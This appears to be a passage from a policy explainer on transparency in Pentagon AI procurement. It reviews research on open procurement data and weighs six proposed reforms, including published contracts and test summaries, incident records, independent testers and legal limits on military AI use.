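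They also studied new data systems in Mexico and Paraguay, with some unfavourable results. In Mexico, the share of contracts with a single bidder rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the data covered only three months before and after the change. In Paraguay, the share of repeat winners rose by 5%. Across the three countries, Adam and colleagues found no consistent short-term benefit. Groups that promote open contracting helped pay for the research, so its sponsors had no obvious interest in this result.

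The study may have missed some benefits of disclosure, because journalists and watchdogs may need more than a year to learn to use new data, and all three countries already published a good deal before their reforms. The Pentagon publishes much less about its OT agreements, so there may be more to gain from disclosing them.

#### More competition, worse performance

*The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) examines the effect of making the EU's past procurement notices easy to download in bulk. Officials became more likely to use open bidding for contracts large enough to appear in the database. Scrutiny by journalists and nonprofits appears to have been one reason. Making old records easy to search may therefore influence later purchases.

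But those contracts also became more likely to need costly changes later. Sanchez-Graells reports in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes* that an earlier version of the study put the increase at 2.9 percentage points. Duguay and colleagues think open bidding made it harder for officials to choose suppliers they privately knew to be reliable.

Pentagon contracts provide similar evidence. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) uses the $25,000 threshold for advertising to study defence contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Contracts just above and just below the threshold should be much alike, apart from the advertising.

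Advertising increased the number of bids by about 60% and cut prices by 6%, which would lower a $30,000 price to about $28,200. But advertised contracts were 7% more likely to go over budget and 8% more likely to run late. These problems were mainly in services and complex purchases, and arose mostly because different companies won the work. The researchers estimate that the Pentagon could cut average costs by 1.5% if it advertised nearly all simple purchases but few complex ones. They also cite an Italian study in which advertising lowered prices without causing delays.

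### How far do these results apply to AI?

The findings on price are relevant to AI but should be applied with some caution. In the EU, 50–60% of contracts in sectors such as IT and telecommunications receive only one bid, compared with about 23% of contracts overall, according to the economist Vítězslav Titl. Governments may therefore have plenty of room to increase competition when they buy software. But only a few companies can build frontier models, and advertising contracts can't quickly increase that number. The $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements is also 5,000 times the value of the largest contracts that Carril and colleagues studied.

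The results are much less informative about limits on use. In ordinary procurement, a losing bidder has reason to complain about an unfair competition, but less reason to complain that the winner's contract allows surveillance. It may want the same term in its own contract. The people under surveillance have a stronger reason to object but may never learn about it. None of these studies measured whether a government kept to a limit on use, or whether the product was safe.

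Still, publishing early may have the same advantage for AI contracts. GSA narrowed its draft AI clause after vendors and civil-society groups objected. They could read the whole text, and GSA could change it before adding it to contracts. But vendors got much of what they wanted, so early publication may mainly help groups that can afford procurement lawyers.

### What are the main proposals?

Six reforms address different weaknesses. The table lists a related proposal for each, though some of these cover only part of the idea.

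| Reform | Related proposal | Step it mainly helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post redacted contracts by default | Brennan Center | Learn | Staff to review and redact them |
| Announce changes to important terms | Senator Slotkin's bill, in part | Learn | Tracking amendments and policies |
| Publish test summaries | Brennan Center | Judge | More testing staff |
| Record incidents | Senate defence bill | Learn and judge | Reporting and investigation |
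| Use independent testers | Federation of American Scientists; Brennan Center | Judge | Money and extra time |
| Set limits by law | Several members of Congress; Tillipman | Impose a consequence | Less flexibility |

#### Posting contracts by default

Outsiders often need to sue to read an AI contract. Agencies could instead post a redacted copy of each one when they sign it. In the Brennan Center's report, Toh and Ayoub propose that national security agencies publish unclassified summaries of "high-impact" AI systems, links to procurement records, and information on how they managed the risks. This more modest proposal would take less work than redacting whole contracts, but officials would decide what to include in the summaries.

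The strongest objection to more disclosure is that it could harm security. An enemy might work out a planned operation by combining individually harmless details from several contracts, such as a language in one, a military base in another and a delivery date in a third. Reviewers could look for such combinations, but they might then redact almost everything. A rule could limit the redactions by listing the terms that agencies must normally publish, such as permitted uses, who tests the model and who can suspend it.

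Some vendors might also refuse to sell to the government if it routinely published their contracts. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed agreements in May despite the February controversy, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. But those agreements are apparently unpublished, so they are weak evidence that vendors would accept routine publication.

A posting rule would also need to cover resale. Toh and Ayoub note that when an agency buys through a reseller, the public record does not always name the company that developed the technology. An agency could require the reseller to disclose the developer's name and any limits the developer's licence places on use.

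#### Announcing changed terms

A published contract can mislead readers if the parties later amend it. Its limits can also change without an amendment if they depend on Pentagon policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract preserves the policies in force when it signed. But if another vendor's contract simply requires the Pentagon to follow whatever policy is current, a new directive could weaken that contract's limits.

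Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act includes five-day unclassified notices with classified annexes, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Notices about every contract amendment would make the important ones hard to find, so a rule might cover only changes to permitted uses, safeguards and testing.

The main objection is that a notice could reveal military plans. If the Pentagon announced that it had lifted a limit on drones in the Pacific, an enemy would learn something useful. Officials could put such details in a classified annex, but, as congress.wiki warns, they could also use the annex to hide what the public most needs to know.

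#### Publishing test summaries

People can't judge a military AI system without knowing how well it works. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that the targeting technology developed under Project Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow. Soldiers managed 84%. These figures may be out of date, but they show that comparing a system with humans can be more useful than reporting its score alone.

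Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, to test more AI systems and keep publishing unclassified annual reports. That would cost money, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Disclosure could reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy. The other main objection is that officials who expect embarrassing headlines may run fewer or easier tests. Disclosure would therefore work better if the law also required testing and a specialist office chose the test conditions.

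#### Recording incidents

A contract describes what should happen, so publishing it would not show how a system behaves in use. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI and autonomous weapons. If three units each reported that a model had confused ambulances with military trucks, investigators could see a pattern that no single unit would notice.

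Liang does not mention public access to the repository. A repository closed to the public could still help commanders and inspectors, but the public would have to rely on them to act.

The strongest objection to more disclosure is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. The Pentagon could protect staff who report honest errors, but it would still need to punish serious misconduct. It could also publish the number and types of incidents without naming units or locations.

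#### Using independent testers

Toh and Ayoub criticise the Pentagon for relying on Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, to develop a framework for testing such models. They also report that industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. They compare this with how the American aviation regulator relied on Boeing to oversee parts of Boeing's own work, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes.

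The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for funding. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. Publishing the criteria would be cheap, and companies that officials turned down could check the decision against them.

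The main drawback of outside assessment is that it takes time. The government's access lasts at most 30 days, so an assessor who needed two weeks to review each model could use almost half of that time. The centres could shorten the process by checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing only disputed results.

Independent testing can improve a judgement without requiring anyone to act on it. Under the Federation's proposal, government agencies would still make the final decision. Testers also need access to the product, so Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs for audits. Some vendors might charge more for those rights or refuse to grant them.

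#### Setting limits by law

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of the legal limits that Tillipman wants in place of contract terms:

- Slotkin's bill would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to spy on Americans, or using it to launch nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The defence secretary could waive the limit on lethal force in writing.
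- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covers similar subjects and would set up a clear chain of human responsibility. It had no co-sponsors when she announced it in June, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).
- The Senate committee's NDAA text would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

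The committee text has the broadest support because the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a Democratic bill. However, Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. In late October, while the NDAA was still pending, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits in the final law.

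Toh and Ayoub also support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying personal data that the Constitution or other laws protect. The act would apply whichever model an agency used, whereas OpenAI's amendment restricts the use of purchased data only with OpenAI's models.

The strongest objection to legal limits is that Congress may get them wrong and take years to correct them. A strict rule could block a useful defence against a fast-moving attack, and a vague one could change little. The Senate text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from existing Pentagon policy, and Liang says it has lacked a clear definition. Waivers add flexibility, but a defense secretary who granted them routinely could make the limits a matter of Pentagon policy again.

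Legal limits would also need enforcement. Toh and Ayoub point out that courts almost never examine the conduct of war or covert surveillance, and that Congress often lacks the expertise to do so. They propose a science and technology hub to advise lawmakers. With such advice and access to the targeting records that the Senate text requires, a committee could check whether individual strikes complied with the law instead of relying on the Pentagon's assurance.
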